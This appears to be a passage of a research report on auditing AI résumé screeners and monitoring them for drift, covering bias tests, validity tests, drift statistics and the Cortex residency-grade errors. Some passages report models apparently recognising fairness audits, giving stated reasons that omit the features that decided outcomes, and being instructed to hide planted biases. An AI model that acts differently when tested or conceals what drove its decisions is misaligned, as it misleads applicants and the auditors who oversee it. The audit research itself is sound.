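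Keyword matching was much more stable in this test, with flip rates of 4.0% for BM25 and 5.2% for TF-IDF, but its validity was about chance (0.488 and 0.476). The flip rates were low because the rewrites deliberately kept many of the phrases that the formulas match. Replacing those phrases with synonyms would probably have changed far more decisions. A vendor could truthfully advertise that 96% of such a system's decisions survived a change of presentation, even though its validity was this poor.

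The prompt format also affected the results. Llama-3.1-8B's validity was only 0.622 when the prompt lacked the chat format the model was trained on. For the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, using its chat format raised validity from 0.287 to 0.576 but also raised the flip rate from 36% to 46%. An auditor should therefore test the employer's exact setup, not just the underlying model.

All six are open models with at most about 8 billion parameters, and larger current models may do much better. The experiment rewrote both résumés in a pair in the same way, so it could not have detected a fixed bonus for polished writing.

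### Pairs with a known better candidate

Validity tests need candidates whose correct ranking is known. Castleman and colleagues constructed such candidates from job postings rather than relying on past hiring decisions, which may have been wrong. They collected 186 postings from employers that use Greenhouse and had a language model split each one into required and preferred qualifications. They used another prompt to generate a résumé that met exactly the requirements. They then removed one, two or three required qualifications to create a weaker candidate, and added the same number of preferred qualifications to create a stronger one.

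The screener saw both résumés at once and could choose one or abstain. When the résumés differed by three qualifications, GPT-5 chose the stronger candidate in 98% to 99% of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés. When they differed by one, it did so in 83% to 90%. GPT-4o-mini chose the stronger candidate in 86% to 97% of pairs that differed by three qualifications and 50% to 59% of pairs that differed by one. Small differences matter most in practice because applicants near a cutoff tend to have similar qualifications.

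For eight of the nine models, at least 84% of these failures were refusals to choose. In the rest, the model chose the weaker candidate. If a recruiter reads both applications after a refusal, the better candidate still has a fair chance, but an employer who breaks ties at random will reject that candidate half the time.

Castleman and colleagues also tested pairs with equal qualifications, where the right answer was to decline to choose. They reworded the résumés and gave each a different indication of race or gender. These are the results for software-engineering jobs.

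| Model | Chose the stronger candidate | Declined to choose between equals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 37% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 95% |

Gemma 3 12B would look excellent if tested only on unequal pairs, as would Llama 3.3 70B if tested only on equal ones. Llama 3.3 70B did well on equal pairs partly because it often declined to choose. In another test, based on real résumés from an online forum, it correctly declined in 98% of equal pairs but chose the stronger candidate in only 43% of unequal ones. When a model fails on equal pairs, an auditor can't tell from the test whether the new wording or the sign of race or gender caused the failure, because both changed together.

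Average validity was 9 percentage points lower on the forum résumés than on the synthetic ones, so Castleman and colleagues describe their main figures as optimistic compared with real hiring. However, validity generally improved with newer and larger models, and the newest ones they tested date from 2025.

### The form of the question

A screener's validity also depends on the output format the employer asks for. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, made 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India by the same method of adding and removing qualifications. They tested four large open models in six formats: a pass/fail decision, a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés and a ranking of four.

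Fifteen specialists also compared the original résumés with edited ones, and about 80% of their 186 judgments agreed with the intended order. That is good support for the method, but it suggests that not everyone will prefer the candidate who is supposed to be better, and that a screener that disagrees with the intended order isn't always wrong.

To compare formats, Roy and colleagues evaluated each résumé 20 times and averaged the results. The table shows the share of the 14 jobs for which the average fell after they removed one required qualification.

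| Model | Pass/fail | Score from 0 to 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax-M3 | 7% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 79% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 100% |

The comparison somewhat favors numerical scores. Even if removing a qualification had no effect, random variation between calls could lower the average score in up to half of the jobs, while a model that passes everyone would show no change in its pass/fail decisions. But the pass/fail results are a serious problem if the missing qualification is required. Even after Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from the résumé, Nemotron-3-Ultra passed it less often in only 14% of the jobs.

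MiniMax-M3 gave a backend engineer's original résumé an average score of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 when three of the required qualifications were removed and rose to 81.2 when three preferred ones were added. In pass/fail mode, the model passed all three versions every time. The score gives the employer information that the pass/fail decision leaves out, but the employer still has to choose a cutoff. The cutoff that best reproduced each model's pass/fail decisions ranged from 53 for MiniMax-M3 to 73 for two of the others, so each model needs its own cutoff, as does each updated version.

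A checklist screener asks the model whether the résumé contains evidence of each qualification. All four models reliably noticed added qualifications, but when Roy and colleagues removed three required ones, MiniMax-M3 recognized only 26% of the removed qualifications as missing, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro recognized 87%. An auditor should therefore test a checklist screener on résumés with missing qualifications, because a model that marks everything as present does well on complete ones.

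When a model compares résumés side by side, their order affects its choice. All four models chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half of the time when it came first. In rankings of four, the strongest résumé was most likely to be ranked first when it was listed last. But an audit of five other models, which I describe below, found an advantage for candidates listed first. An auditor can measure the effect by presenting each pair in both orders, or avoid it by scoring each résumé in a separate prompt, as Chen and Xiao did.

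### Who falls off the shortlist?

The flip rate doesn't show whether an edit costs anyone a place on the shortlist. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, measure this directly. For a shortlist of length n,

exclusion = (number of the top n résumés that rank below n after an edit) / n

If the auditor edits each of the top five résumés and two of them drop to sixth or lower, exclusion is 40%. As the formula is written, each edited résumé is ranked against the unedited versions of the others. The measure would therefore detect the screener described above, which adds 15 points for polish, if the auditor removed the polish from résumés at the top.

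Seshadri and colleagues tested four embedding models that rank résumés by their similarity to a job posting. Changing the name to suggest a different race or gender removed an average of 46% of the résumés in the top five. The suggested race or gender probably wasn't the main cause, because replacing one name with another from the same group had a similar effect. Replacing line breaks with spaces, a change few people would consider relevant to the job, also removed résumés from the top five. With the model mistral-embed, it removed 73% of them.

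These percentages depend on the other résumés in the pool. Across shortlists of different lengths, changing names excluded 32% of résumés in a set written by a language model and 25% in a more varied public collection. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that the generated résumés were more alike, so a smaller change in score was enough to move one off the list. An employer would therefore need to measure exclusion among its own applicants. The exclusion rate also doesn't show whether the excluded applicants were better qualified than those who replaced them.

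An employer that uses a fixed threshold needs a different test, which checks whether the same person gets the same score each time. *Fairness Is Not Enough* describes an earlier audit by Rhea and colleagues, who called this locational stability and distinguished it from rank-order stability, which means that candidates stay in the same order. The model update in the earlier example, which lowered every score equally, preserved only rank-order stability. Rhea and colleagues found substantial instability in two commercial tools that predict personality, Humantic AI and Crystal, including when only the résumé's file format changed.

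### Why name-swap audits disagree

In a name-swap audit, the auditor submits the same résumé under names that suggest different races or genders. This tests whether the result stays the same when the name changes, so a screener can pass without being able to judge candidates. *Fairness Is Not Enough* therefore added a competence test to its audit of eight widely used AI platforms. The test included résumés that didn't fit the job and résumés with manipulated keywords. Several models that looked relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience, so their even treatment of different groups was not evidence that they judged applicants fairly.

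Name-swap results vary widely. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan found that models preferred résumés with White-associated names over those with Black-associated names in 85% of tests, according to *Fairness Is Not Enough*. Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models on 24,024 pairs each and found a smaller, less consistent effect. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, returned "yes" 2.1 percentage points more often for White-sounding names than for Black-sounding names. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favored Black-sounding names, by up to 3.0 points. The gender results changed similarly, from favoring men to favoring women or showing no gap.

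Roy and colleagues found no significant overall difference between surnames associated with India's constitutionally protected castes and other surnames. They report little or no bias in the models they tested. But for names associated with different American racial and ethnic groups, they found 29 significant differences in Nemotron-3-Ultra and none in the other three models. The average result therefore hides a problem with one model, and an employer that uses that model should test it further.

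Some of the reported gaps between individual names are large. GPT-OSS-120B scored the same weakened résumé at 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Other examples went in the opposite direction. Anyone who searches thousands of scores for the largest gaps will find some even if the variation is random, so these pairs are better evidence of instability than of caste bias.

Gao and colleagues show that part of the disagreement comes from differences between models. The way an audit summarizes its results also matters. A figure such as 85% of tests measures how often a preference appeared, but not how large it was. Seshadri and colleagues applied another of Wilson and Caliskan's measures, the share of tests that detect an uneven mix of groups among the top résumés. The share averaged about 4% when they tested each job posting separately, and 31% when they combined the postings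 for each occupation. They used the same models both times and attribute the increase mainly to the larger samples, which make small differences easier to detect.

Differences in opposite directions can also cancel out in a net gap. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two candidates in 3,643 of Gao and colleagues' pairs, or 15%. By my calculation from the reported gap, about 2,180 of those pairs favored the Black-sounding name and 1,460 favored the White-sounding one. The net gap of 3 points measures the model's average preference between the groups, but the name affected a much larger share of decisions. An audit should report both the net gap and the share of pairs with different answers. It should also swap names within the same group to see how much of the 15% would occur with any change of name.

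Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) show how the choice of measure can change the verdict in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. The researchers, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, applied nine measures to the same set of synthetic candidates. Changes in scores and in who made the shortlist stayed within their limits, but measures of rank changes and ranking quality gave borderline results. One of these occurred even for the neutral version of the résumés, which suggests that a borderline result isn't always a sign of bias.

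### What a result of "no bias" can rule out

Some researchers suspected that the results conflicted because the question had been asked in different forms. A study of charitable aid had found that models favored minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalized some of these applicants when ranking requests side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, varying the names on 12 base profiles in each field.

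None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the gap in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +0.2. This interval is narrow enough to rule out a gap like the one in GPT-3.5-turbo, at least on average across these five models.

The ranking results are less precise. After Vohra and Ravikiran collected more data for hiring, they could rule out a penalty larger than 0.052 places in a ranking of four. The smallest effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 places for lending and 0.232 for triage. A triage screener with a penalty of 0.1 places could therefore have passed the audit.

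An auditor can test an audit's sensitivity by planting a known bias in the data and trying to recover it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted a disparity of 0.50 and measured 0.48, with an interval that clearly excluded zero. When they planted 0.10, they measured 0.08, but the interval ran from −0.07 to 0.22. If an audit can't reliably detect a bias of 0.10, a null result doesn't rule out a bias of that size.

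The models may also detect that they are being audited. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them applications that were identical except for the applicant's race or hobby, the models returned a tie for every set. Asked later what the request had been for, they usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. Such a test shows little about how the models treat ordinary applicants. It doesn't prove that the ties masked a preference, because a tie is also the right answer for these applications.

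Vohra and Ravikiran also mixed applications of different quality and rotated the names across them, so that no single prompt looked like a comparison of races. In these disguised rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places, which was about as large as the largest effect of race, or larger. An auditor who always listed the White-sounding name first could have mistaken this effect of order for racial bias.

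### Small edits and missing passages

Validity and stability tests are both forms of behavioral testing, in which a tester makes a controlled edit and checks whether the output changes as it should. CheckList, a method Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, is the best-known version for language software. An auditor can use this approach without access to the model's internals, but will find only the faults someone thought to test for.

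*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a partly automated way to find features that affect a model's decisions. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests possible features. Another step adds or removes each feature in a larger set of applications, and a statistical test compares the results. In loan applications, the method found that two Gemma models approved applicants more often when they were described in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points. An audit limited to race and gender would have missed that preference.

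The same project shows how hard it is to change one feature without changing another. A quality check discarded 42% of the suggested features because of this risk. For example, making an application more formal could also make it sound more financially responsible. The auditor should therefore read a sample of the edits before trusting the result.

An auditor can also remove parts of an application and see how the score changes. Roy and colleagues estimated these effects for the backend engineer's résumé. When they removed the evidence of work with databases, GPT-OSS-120B's score fell by about 20 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 4. Removing the evidence of automated testing raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by 2 points, although the job required it.

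An auditor who removes one passage at a time can miss evidence that appears twice. If a résumé mentions SQL in two places and the screener gives 10 points for at least one mention, deleting either mention alone doesn't change the score, so each seems unimportant. Deleting both lowers the score by 10 points. Auditors can catch this by removing combinations of passages, as Roy and colleagues did. Deleting a passage also shortens the résumé, so the auditor should compare the effect with that of deleting an irrelevant passage of the same length.

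### Attribution and stated reasons

Feature attribution divides a score among the words or passages that contributed to it. One common method uses Shapley values, which average a passage's effect over every order in which the auditor could add the passages. In the SQL example, whichever mention the auditor adds first raises the score by 10 points, and the other doesn't change it. Each mention comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a value of 5.

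Attribution helps auditors find suspicious features. In the earlier example of an employer that had hired from one university, it could reveal that the classifier gave a large weight to "results-driven". But it doesn't show whether a feature is legitimate, and a large weight on a relevant word can be misleading. If "SQL" adds 10 points, the screener may be detecting database experience, or it may give the same 10 points to anyone who lists the word. To find out, the auditor has to compare the scores of an applicant who describes real database work and one who only names the skill.

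An LLM screener can also give reasons for its decision, but these are unreliable evidence of what caused it. Castleman and colleagues found that models sometimes described two candidates as equally qualified and then chose one for "better formatting", even though the résumés were formatted similarly. An auditor can catch a false reason like this by checking it against the applications, but a true reason can still leave out the factor that decided the outcome.

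Arcuschin and colleagues tested for such omissions in hiring, lending and university admissions. They looked for features that changed a model's decisions but were cited as a justification in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debt as too high in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Each explanation would look reasonable to someone who saw only one version.

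In hiring, the method found unmentioned preferences for female candidates in five of seven models, and for candidates with Black-sounding names in five. Most of these effects were between 3 and 5 percentage points. If a model's stated reasons omit a feature, that is therefore only weak evidence that the feature had no effect. Mentioning a feature doesn't prove that it had an effect either. Grok 4.1 Fast often commented on applicants' demographics, but in loan decisions it sometimes added that they were irrelevant.

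To test their method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favor or penalize certain features and hide this when explaining its decisions. The method detected 85% of these hidden biases. It is less suited to detecting instability, because its statistical test detects features that push decisions more often in one direction than the other. If a new layout switched 50 applicants from fail to pass and 50 others from pass to fail, the test would find no bias, despite the 100 changed decisions.

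## How can a shift be noticed when rejected people's outcomes are never seen?

An employer can notice many shifts by comparing new applications or scores with old ones, without knowing who was qualified. But this comparison can't show whether the screener is rejecting more people who are qualified. To find that out, someone has to assess a sample of the people it rejected.

### Why the records can look good

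*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) illustrates the difficulty with bail. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge released that person, so the recorded outcomes are not a random sample of all defendants. Medicine has a closely related problem called verification bias, which arises when only selected patients get the definitive test for a disease (*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, 2026).

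An employer's records can look better while its screener gets worse. In the earlier example of a stricter model with a fixed threshold, the number of qualified people who passed fell from 800 to 630, but the number of unqualified people who passed fell further, from 900 to 340. The share of interviewees who were qualified therefore rose from 47% to 65%, and interviewers would probably have welcomed the new model, even though wrongful rejections rose from 200 to 370.

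The performance of new hires is even less informative, because an employer with 20 jobs can find 20 good people among 630 about as easily as among 800. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) includes an extreme case, a toy model in which everyone who gets through succeeds, so the records would look perfect no matter how many good applicants the classifier had turned away.

Selective labels can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated a model with a true recall of 75%. Recall appeared to be 85% when easy cases were more likely to have recorded outcomes, and 63% when hard cases were more likely to have them.

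Researchers can sometimes estimate what would have happened to rejected people. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) studied interview decisions at a Fortune 500 company. They estimated rejected applicants' chances of being hired, had they been interviewed, from the results of interviewed applicants with similar résumés. This works only if the recruiters had no relevant information that the researchers lacked. The researchers also compared strict and lenient recruiters, to whom the company had assigned applicants at random. The applicants strict recruiters selected did no better than those lenient recruiters selected, so the strict recruiters don't seem to have been recognizing ability that the résumés didn't show.

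Both methods depend on similar applicants getting different decisions. If one classifier applies the same threshold to everybody, nobody who scores below it gets an interview, and the employer has no comparable applicants to use in estimating how the rejected ones would have done. An employer that replaces its recruiters with a single classifier therefore loses the variation in decisions it could have used to check the classifier.

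### Comparing old and new applications

A two-sample test estimates whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution. To use one on applications, a developer can turn each text into an embedding and compare the old and new values of each number in it. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions,

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

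where F(x) is the share of values at or below x. An embedding may have 384 numbers, and at the 5% level about 19 of them would trigger a false alarm by chance. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing 5% by 384, so the developer looks for a p-value below 0.00013.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several such methods on images altered by rotation, noise or other changes. The best method overall ran the test on the outputs of the classifier already in use. It detected 47% of the shifts with 100 new images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. Small shifts were much harder to detect than large ones. The study did not test the methods on text, so the rates for job applications could be quite different.

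A test on the scores would easily detect the writing tool in Case B, which raised only unqualified applicants' scores. The largest gap between the old and new score distributions is 0.34, and 100 applications from each year would almost always be enough to find it. However, if the tool had raised everyone's score by 1.0, the gap would be 0.35, even though a ranked shortlist would still contain the same people. The test therefore can't show whether a change has made 300 qualified people lose their places or has had no effect on who is selected.

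Rabanser and colleagues found a harmless shift of this kind in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Its training and test images should have come from the same distribution, but the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. The test gave overwhelming evidence of a difference, but the difference did no apparent harm to the classifier.

A developer can learn more about a shift by training a second classifier to tell old applications from new ones, using half of each year's applications for training and the rest for testing. If nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about 50% of the time, and with 1,000 test applications even 53% would be unlikely by chance. In the image experiments, this method needed more data than the test on outputs, detecting only 21% of shifts with 100 images and 51% with 1,000.

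A classifier trained to tell new applications from old ones can also rank the new ones by how confidently it identifies them as new. A recruiter who reads the top 20 may see that a parser has jumbled their columns, or that they all contain the same stock phrases. The developer should remove dates first, or the classifier may identify new résumés just by their mentions of 2026. Rabanser and colleagues also suggest having experts label these typical new cases and checking the screening classifier's decisions against the labels.

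### The population stability index

Credit-scoring companies often monitor their models with the population stability index (PSI). It divides scores into bands and compares the share of people in each band before and after:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose 50% of last year's applicants scored low, 30% scored in the middle and 20% scored high, and this year's shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. The low band adds −0.20 × ln(0.6), or 0.102. The middle band adds nothing, and the high band adds 0.20 × ln(2), or 0.139. The total is about 0.24.

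There is no agreed way to interpret the PSI. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives a common rule that treats a PSI from 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change and anything higher as substantial. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, calls anything above 0.2 significant. Under the first rule, an employer whose share of high-scoring applicants had doubled would have classed the change as small.

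Neither rule accounts for the number of applications. With three bands and no real change, the index will still exceed about 5.99 × (1/n + 1/m) by chance in 5% of comparisons, where n and m are the numbers of old and new applications. That limit is 0.24 with 50 applications in each period and 0.0012 with 10,000. A small employer could therefore get 0.24 by chance, while a large one will find statistically significant changes that are too small to matter. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) extends this kind of calculation to related measures and gives a method for planning sample sizes.

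Frequent testing causes more false alarms. If an employer tests 20 unrelated features every day at the 5% level, it will get at least one false alarm on 64% of days. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) warns that engineers start to ignore or switch off alarms that go off too often.

### Estimating errors without outcomes

A developer who assumes what kind of shift has occurred can estimate how well the screener is performing. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia model trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. If this is a label shift, the model's error rates among ill and healthy patients haven't changed, so the developer can use them to calculate the share of patients who are ill from the share flagged.

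In the running example, the screener passes 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones. If π is the share of new applicants who are qualified, then

share passing = 0.80π + 0.10(1 − π)

so π = (share passing − 0.10) / 0.70. In Case A, 10,000 more unqualified people applied, and 13.5% of all applicants scored above the old threshold. The formula gives a π of 5%, which is correct. In Case B, 43% of applicants scored above the old threshold, so the formula gives 47%, when only 10% were qualified. An employer that trusted this estimate would think it had an exceptionally strong set of applicants.

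With more than two categories, the same calculation uses the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier gives each answer for each true category. Every category must appear in the old data, and the classifier must respond differently to each one. If it passed both groups at the same rate, the formula would divide by zero. The employer also has to know that recall was 80%. Selective labels normally prevent this, so the employer must have assessed at least one sample that included rejected applicants.

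*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) estimates accuracy from the model's confidence instead. Suppose a screener was right about 89% of the old applications whose correct labels are known. The developer finds the confidence level that 89% of those applications exceeded. If only 80% of new applications exceed that level, the estimated accuracy is 80%. The method assumes that confidence is related to correctness in the same way for new applications as for old ones. In tests mostly on images, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

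Garg and colleagues also prove that no such method can work for every kind of shift. Old labelled data and new unlabelled data determine the classifier's new accuracy only if they also determine P(y|x), the chance that an applicant with a given application is qualified. In one of their examples, either covariate shift or label shift could produce the same new inputs, but the classifier's error rate would differ between the two. Any method that estimates the error rate correctly under one shift would therefore be wrong under the other.

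Concept drift can even leave the applications and scores unchanged. In Case C, the company from the earlier example moves its accounts to new software. Of the 1,000 people who would have been qualified, 500 don't know the new software and are replaced by 500 others who do. The screener passes 400 of the 500 people who are still qualified, but only 50 of the 500 newly qualified people, who still score like unqualified applicants. Recall therefore falls from 80% to 45%.

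The table compares the methods, with true values in brackets. For the confidence method, I measured confidence as a score's distance from the old threshold.

| | Case A: more unqualified applicants | Case B: writing tool | Case C: new software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest gap between old and new scores | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Estimated share qualified | 5% (5%) | 47% (10%) | 10% (10%) |
| Estimated accuracy at the old threshold | 89% (89%) | 78% (63%) | 89% (82%) |
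| True recall with 1,700 places | 69% | 50% | 45% |

The methods that estimate errors work well for the label shift in Case A. In Case B, comparing scores detects the change, but both error estimates are far too optimistic. None of the methods detects the change in Case C, which has the lowest recall. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports the same failure in a simulation that gradually weakened the link between one feature and the outcome. One standard measure of drift mostly stayed far below its alarm level, and its occasional alarms did not become more frequent as the link weakened.

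The employer in Case C knows that it has changed its software. It should recheck the screener after any such change in the job, even if no monitor has raised an alert.

### Has the screener itself changed?

A change in scores may come from a new model rather than new applicants. An employer can separate the two by keeping a fixed set of old applications and rescoring them regularly. Since these applications never change, any lasting change in their scores must come from the screener. If the employer stores the original PDFs and runs them through the whole system each time, the check also covers changes in the parser.

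*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested a version of this idea on language models that rate chatbot answers and summaries. The test tracked the gap between the model's ratings and people's ratings of a fixed set of items, and it detected an unannounced switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs. The usual approach, which repeats an ordinary significance test after every new item, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

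Li avoided this with a test that works like a series of bets that the gap has changed. The balance starts at $1, and each bet stakes part of it. If the gap hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the balance will ever reach $20 is at most 5%. The employer can therefore check the result as often as it likes.

An employer can also use the human ratings to tell whether a new model is better or worse. When Sunkavalli compared essay scores across five model updates, agreement with human graders clearly changed in four of them, rising in two and falling in two. Sunkavalli had expected updates to make the scores stricter or more lenient but to leave agreement about the same. An employer should also rescore the fixed set after changing the prompt. When Guo removed one sentence about how strict to be from a prompt, the share of papers rated worth accepting rose by 8 to 21 percentage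 points.

Asking the provider for a dated version of a model may not prevent all changes. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports completely different results from the same experiment on one dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. The paper attributes the difference to a silent update, which is possible. But there were only eight runs each month, and the June result was exactly zero every time, which could also indicate a fault in the experiment.

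Employers should monitor groups of applicants separately, because a change that affects only one group may not show in the average. In Li's experiments, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a drop in quality that affected only one topic, while separate monitors did. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for classifiers that detect toxic comments, likewise tracks mentions of identity groups separately from overall changes in wording. An employer could separately monitor veterans or applicants who upload a certain type of file.

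Published accounts of an employer or vendor monitoring a deployed hiring screener for drift are hard to find, if any exist, though vendors may do it privately. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of the wider field, lists many of the techniques described here, but that isn't evidence of how well they work in hiring.

### Reviewing a random sample of rejections

Experts can measure wrongful rejections directly by assessing a random sample of rejected applicants. In the running example, the screener rejects 8,300 people, of whom 200 are qualified before the writing tool arrives and 500 afterwards. A sample of 300 should contain about 7 qualified people before the tool arrives and about 18 afterwards.

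The actual numbers will vary by chance. If the employer investigates whenever it finds 13 or more qualified people, it will raise a false alarm about 3% of the time and catch the change about 90% of the time. The sample measures the size of the problem less precisely. Finding 18 qualified people implies about 500 wrongful rejections, with a 95% confidence interval from 300 to 770. Since the shortlist has 500 qualified people, recall would be between 39% and 63%.

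This method also works in Case C, where the sample should contain about 20 qualified people, as long as the reviewers judge applicants by the new requirements.

The employer has to scale up the sample result by the number of people it rejected. In Case A it rejects 18,300 people, 310 of them qualified, so a sample of 300 should contain only about 5 qualified people. The count in the sample falls from 7 to 5 even though wrongful rejections have risen from 200 to 310.

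Reviewers' mistakes can distort the estimate badly because so few rejected people are qualified. Suppose reviewers recognize every qualified applicant but also approve 5% of the unqualified ones. They would approve about 22 people in the sample before the writing tool and 32 after it. The employer would estimate about 600 wrongful rejections before the tool, three times the true number. Having a second reviewer check only the approved applications would remove many of these errors with little extra work.

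Reviewers also need better evidence than the screener had. If a writing tool has made unqualified applicants look qualified, an expert who reads the same text may make the same mistake. A phone interview or a short work test would show more, but it costs more and takes the applicant's time.

Corbin and colleagues simulated a similar approach with hospital records. Their models advised doctors not to order blood tests with predictable results. If doctors followed the advice, the hospital would never see the results that the models were surest about, and a standard measure of how well the models ranked cases would be up to 20% below its true value. Corbin and colleagues corrected this by withholding the advice at random in a known share of cases and giving those cases more weight. If the share was 5%, for example, each case counted as 20. The weighted results matched the models' true performance.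 Similarly, an employer that interviewed a random 2% of rejected applicants would count each person interviewed as 50.

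## What has gone wrong outside hiring?

The clearest documented failure outside hiring happened in American medical training in the autumn of 2025, when software that hospitals use to review applicants displayed wrong grades for some of them. No public evidence shows that anyone lost an interview because of the errors, but no public test could have found such a case. Universities and schools also use models to read essays and exam answers, and the evidence there is mostly about how often a model agrees with human readers.

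### Misread grades in residency applications

Residency is the hospital training that American medical graduates need before they can practise on their own. They apply through the Electronic Residency Application Service (ERAS), and each program decides whom to interview. Programs have few numbers to compare applicants by, especially since the first part of the licensing exam became pass/fail in 2022. They can look at grades from clerkships, the hospital placements during medical school, but schools use more than 40 grading scales. The share of students who get honors in a clerkship ranges from 5% at some schools to nearly everyone at others.

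The company Thalamus built Cortex, software for reviewing applications, partly to make these grades comparable. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which runs ERAS, offered Cortex free to all ERAS programs from July 2025. About 1,500 programs use it, according to Futurism's summary of a WIRED investigation.

Thalamus' *Methodology for creation and processing of a novel Transcript Normalization Tool* (2025) describes how Cortex gets the grades. If a transcript PDF contains machine-readable text, the software copies it. If the PDF is a scanned image, a language model transcribes it. A language model then finds the grades for up to seven core clerkships, such as surgery and pediatrics. Cortex can show each grade with a percentile, which is the share of students at the same school in the same period who got that grade or a lower one. When the software can't read a grade reliably,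 it should show a link to the transcript instead.

One misread grade can change a student's percentile a lot. Suppose a school gives 40 of its 100 students honors in surgery, 40 a high pass and 20 a pass. Students with honors are at the 100th percentile, and those with a high pass are at the 60th. If Cortex misreads one student's honors as a high pass, that student drops from the 100th percentile to the 61st.

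The season opened on September 24, 2025, and users soon reported wrong grades. Thalamus' *Cortex Core Clerkship Grades and Transcript Normalization* (2025), posted on October 6, acknowledged a small number of reports and said that the company had corrected every confirmed error. Ten days later, its chief executive wrote in Thalamus' *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* (2025) that the errors came from text recognition on poorly scanned or misaligned documents, not from "AI hallucination".

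The company's own methodology makes that distinction less clear, because it uses a language model to read scanned transcripts, and the model interprets the page using context. Such a model may supply a plausible grade where the scan is illegible. Older text-recognition software is more likely to produce garbled characters, which an automatic check can catch. Thalamus has not said which kind of error occurred.

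It is also unclear how much of the problem was new. Thalamus had just replaced GPT-4o-mini with a model it calls "GPT-5o-mini" (presumably GPT-5-mini, the name in its later post). That year's transcripts included new formats, and many programs were using Cortex for the first time without the usual training. The October 16 post says that accuracy was consistent with earlier years and that the feature dates from 2020. But the methodology says this tool launched in September 2024, which leaves only one earlier season for comparison.

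### What an accuracy of 99.3% means for applicants

Thalamus responded by running the affected transcripts through three OpenAI models and comparing the results. It also began extracting grades from a second document, the evaluation letter that each medical school writes for its students. After checking the output against about 20,000 grades, it reported accuracy above 99.3%.

The second document is a useful check because it records the same grades separately. Agreement among the three models is weaker evidence, since models from the same developer may misread a blurred letter in the same way.

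Even 99.3% accuracy could leave many applicants with wrong grades. If each applicant has seven grades, 0.7% of all grades are wrong, and the errors are spread at random, about 48 of every 1,000 applicants have at least one wrong grade. If the errors are concentrated in bad scans, fewer applicants have wrong grades, but each of them has more. In the extreme case, 7 of every 1,000 applicants have all seven grades wrong.

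Thalamus also published only a combined figure for wrong and missing grades, though it says it tracks both. Reviewers who see that a grade is missing will check the transcript, but they have no reason to check it when a grade is present but wrong.

The errors may also affect some groups more than others. Thalamus started with ten applications from each school it covered, and the only foreign schools it covered were those that send the most applicants. *AI Is Already Screening Your Residency Application*, the tutoring company Elite Medical Prep's summary of a commentary in the medical journal *JAMA*, lists lower accuracy on international transcripts and scanned documents among the known problems, but gives no figures. If the summary is right, the 99.3% average could hide a much higher error rate for graduates of a small foreign school.

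### Did the wrong grades cost anyone an interview?

Thalamus says programs can't filter, sort or automatically reject applicants by the grades Cortex extracts. In this respect, Cortex is a source of information for human reviewers rather than a screening classifier. Thalamus also says that only about 10% of programs had used Cortex to evaluate and select applicants by mid-October. The company had received 10 reports of inaccurate grades among more than 4,000 customer inquiries, and it says faculty found the correct grade in the original documents in every case.

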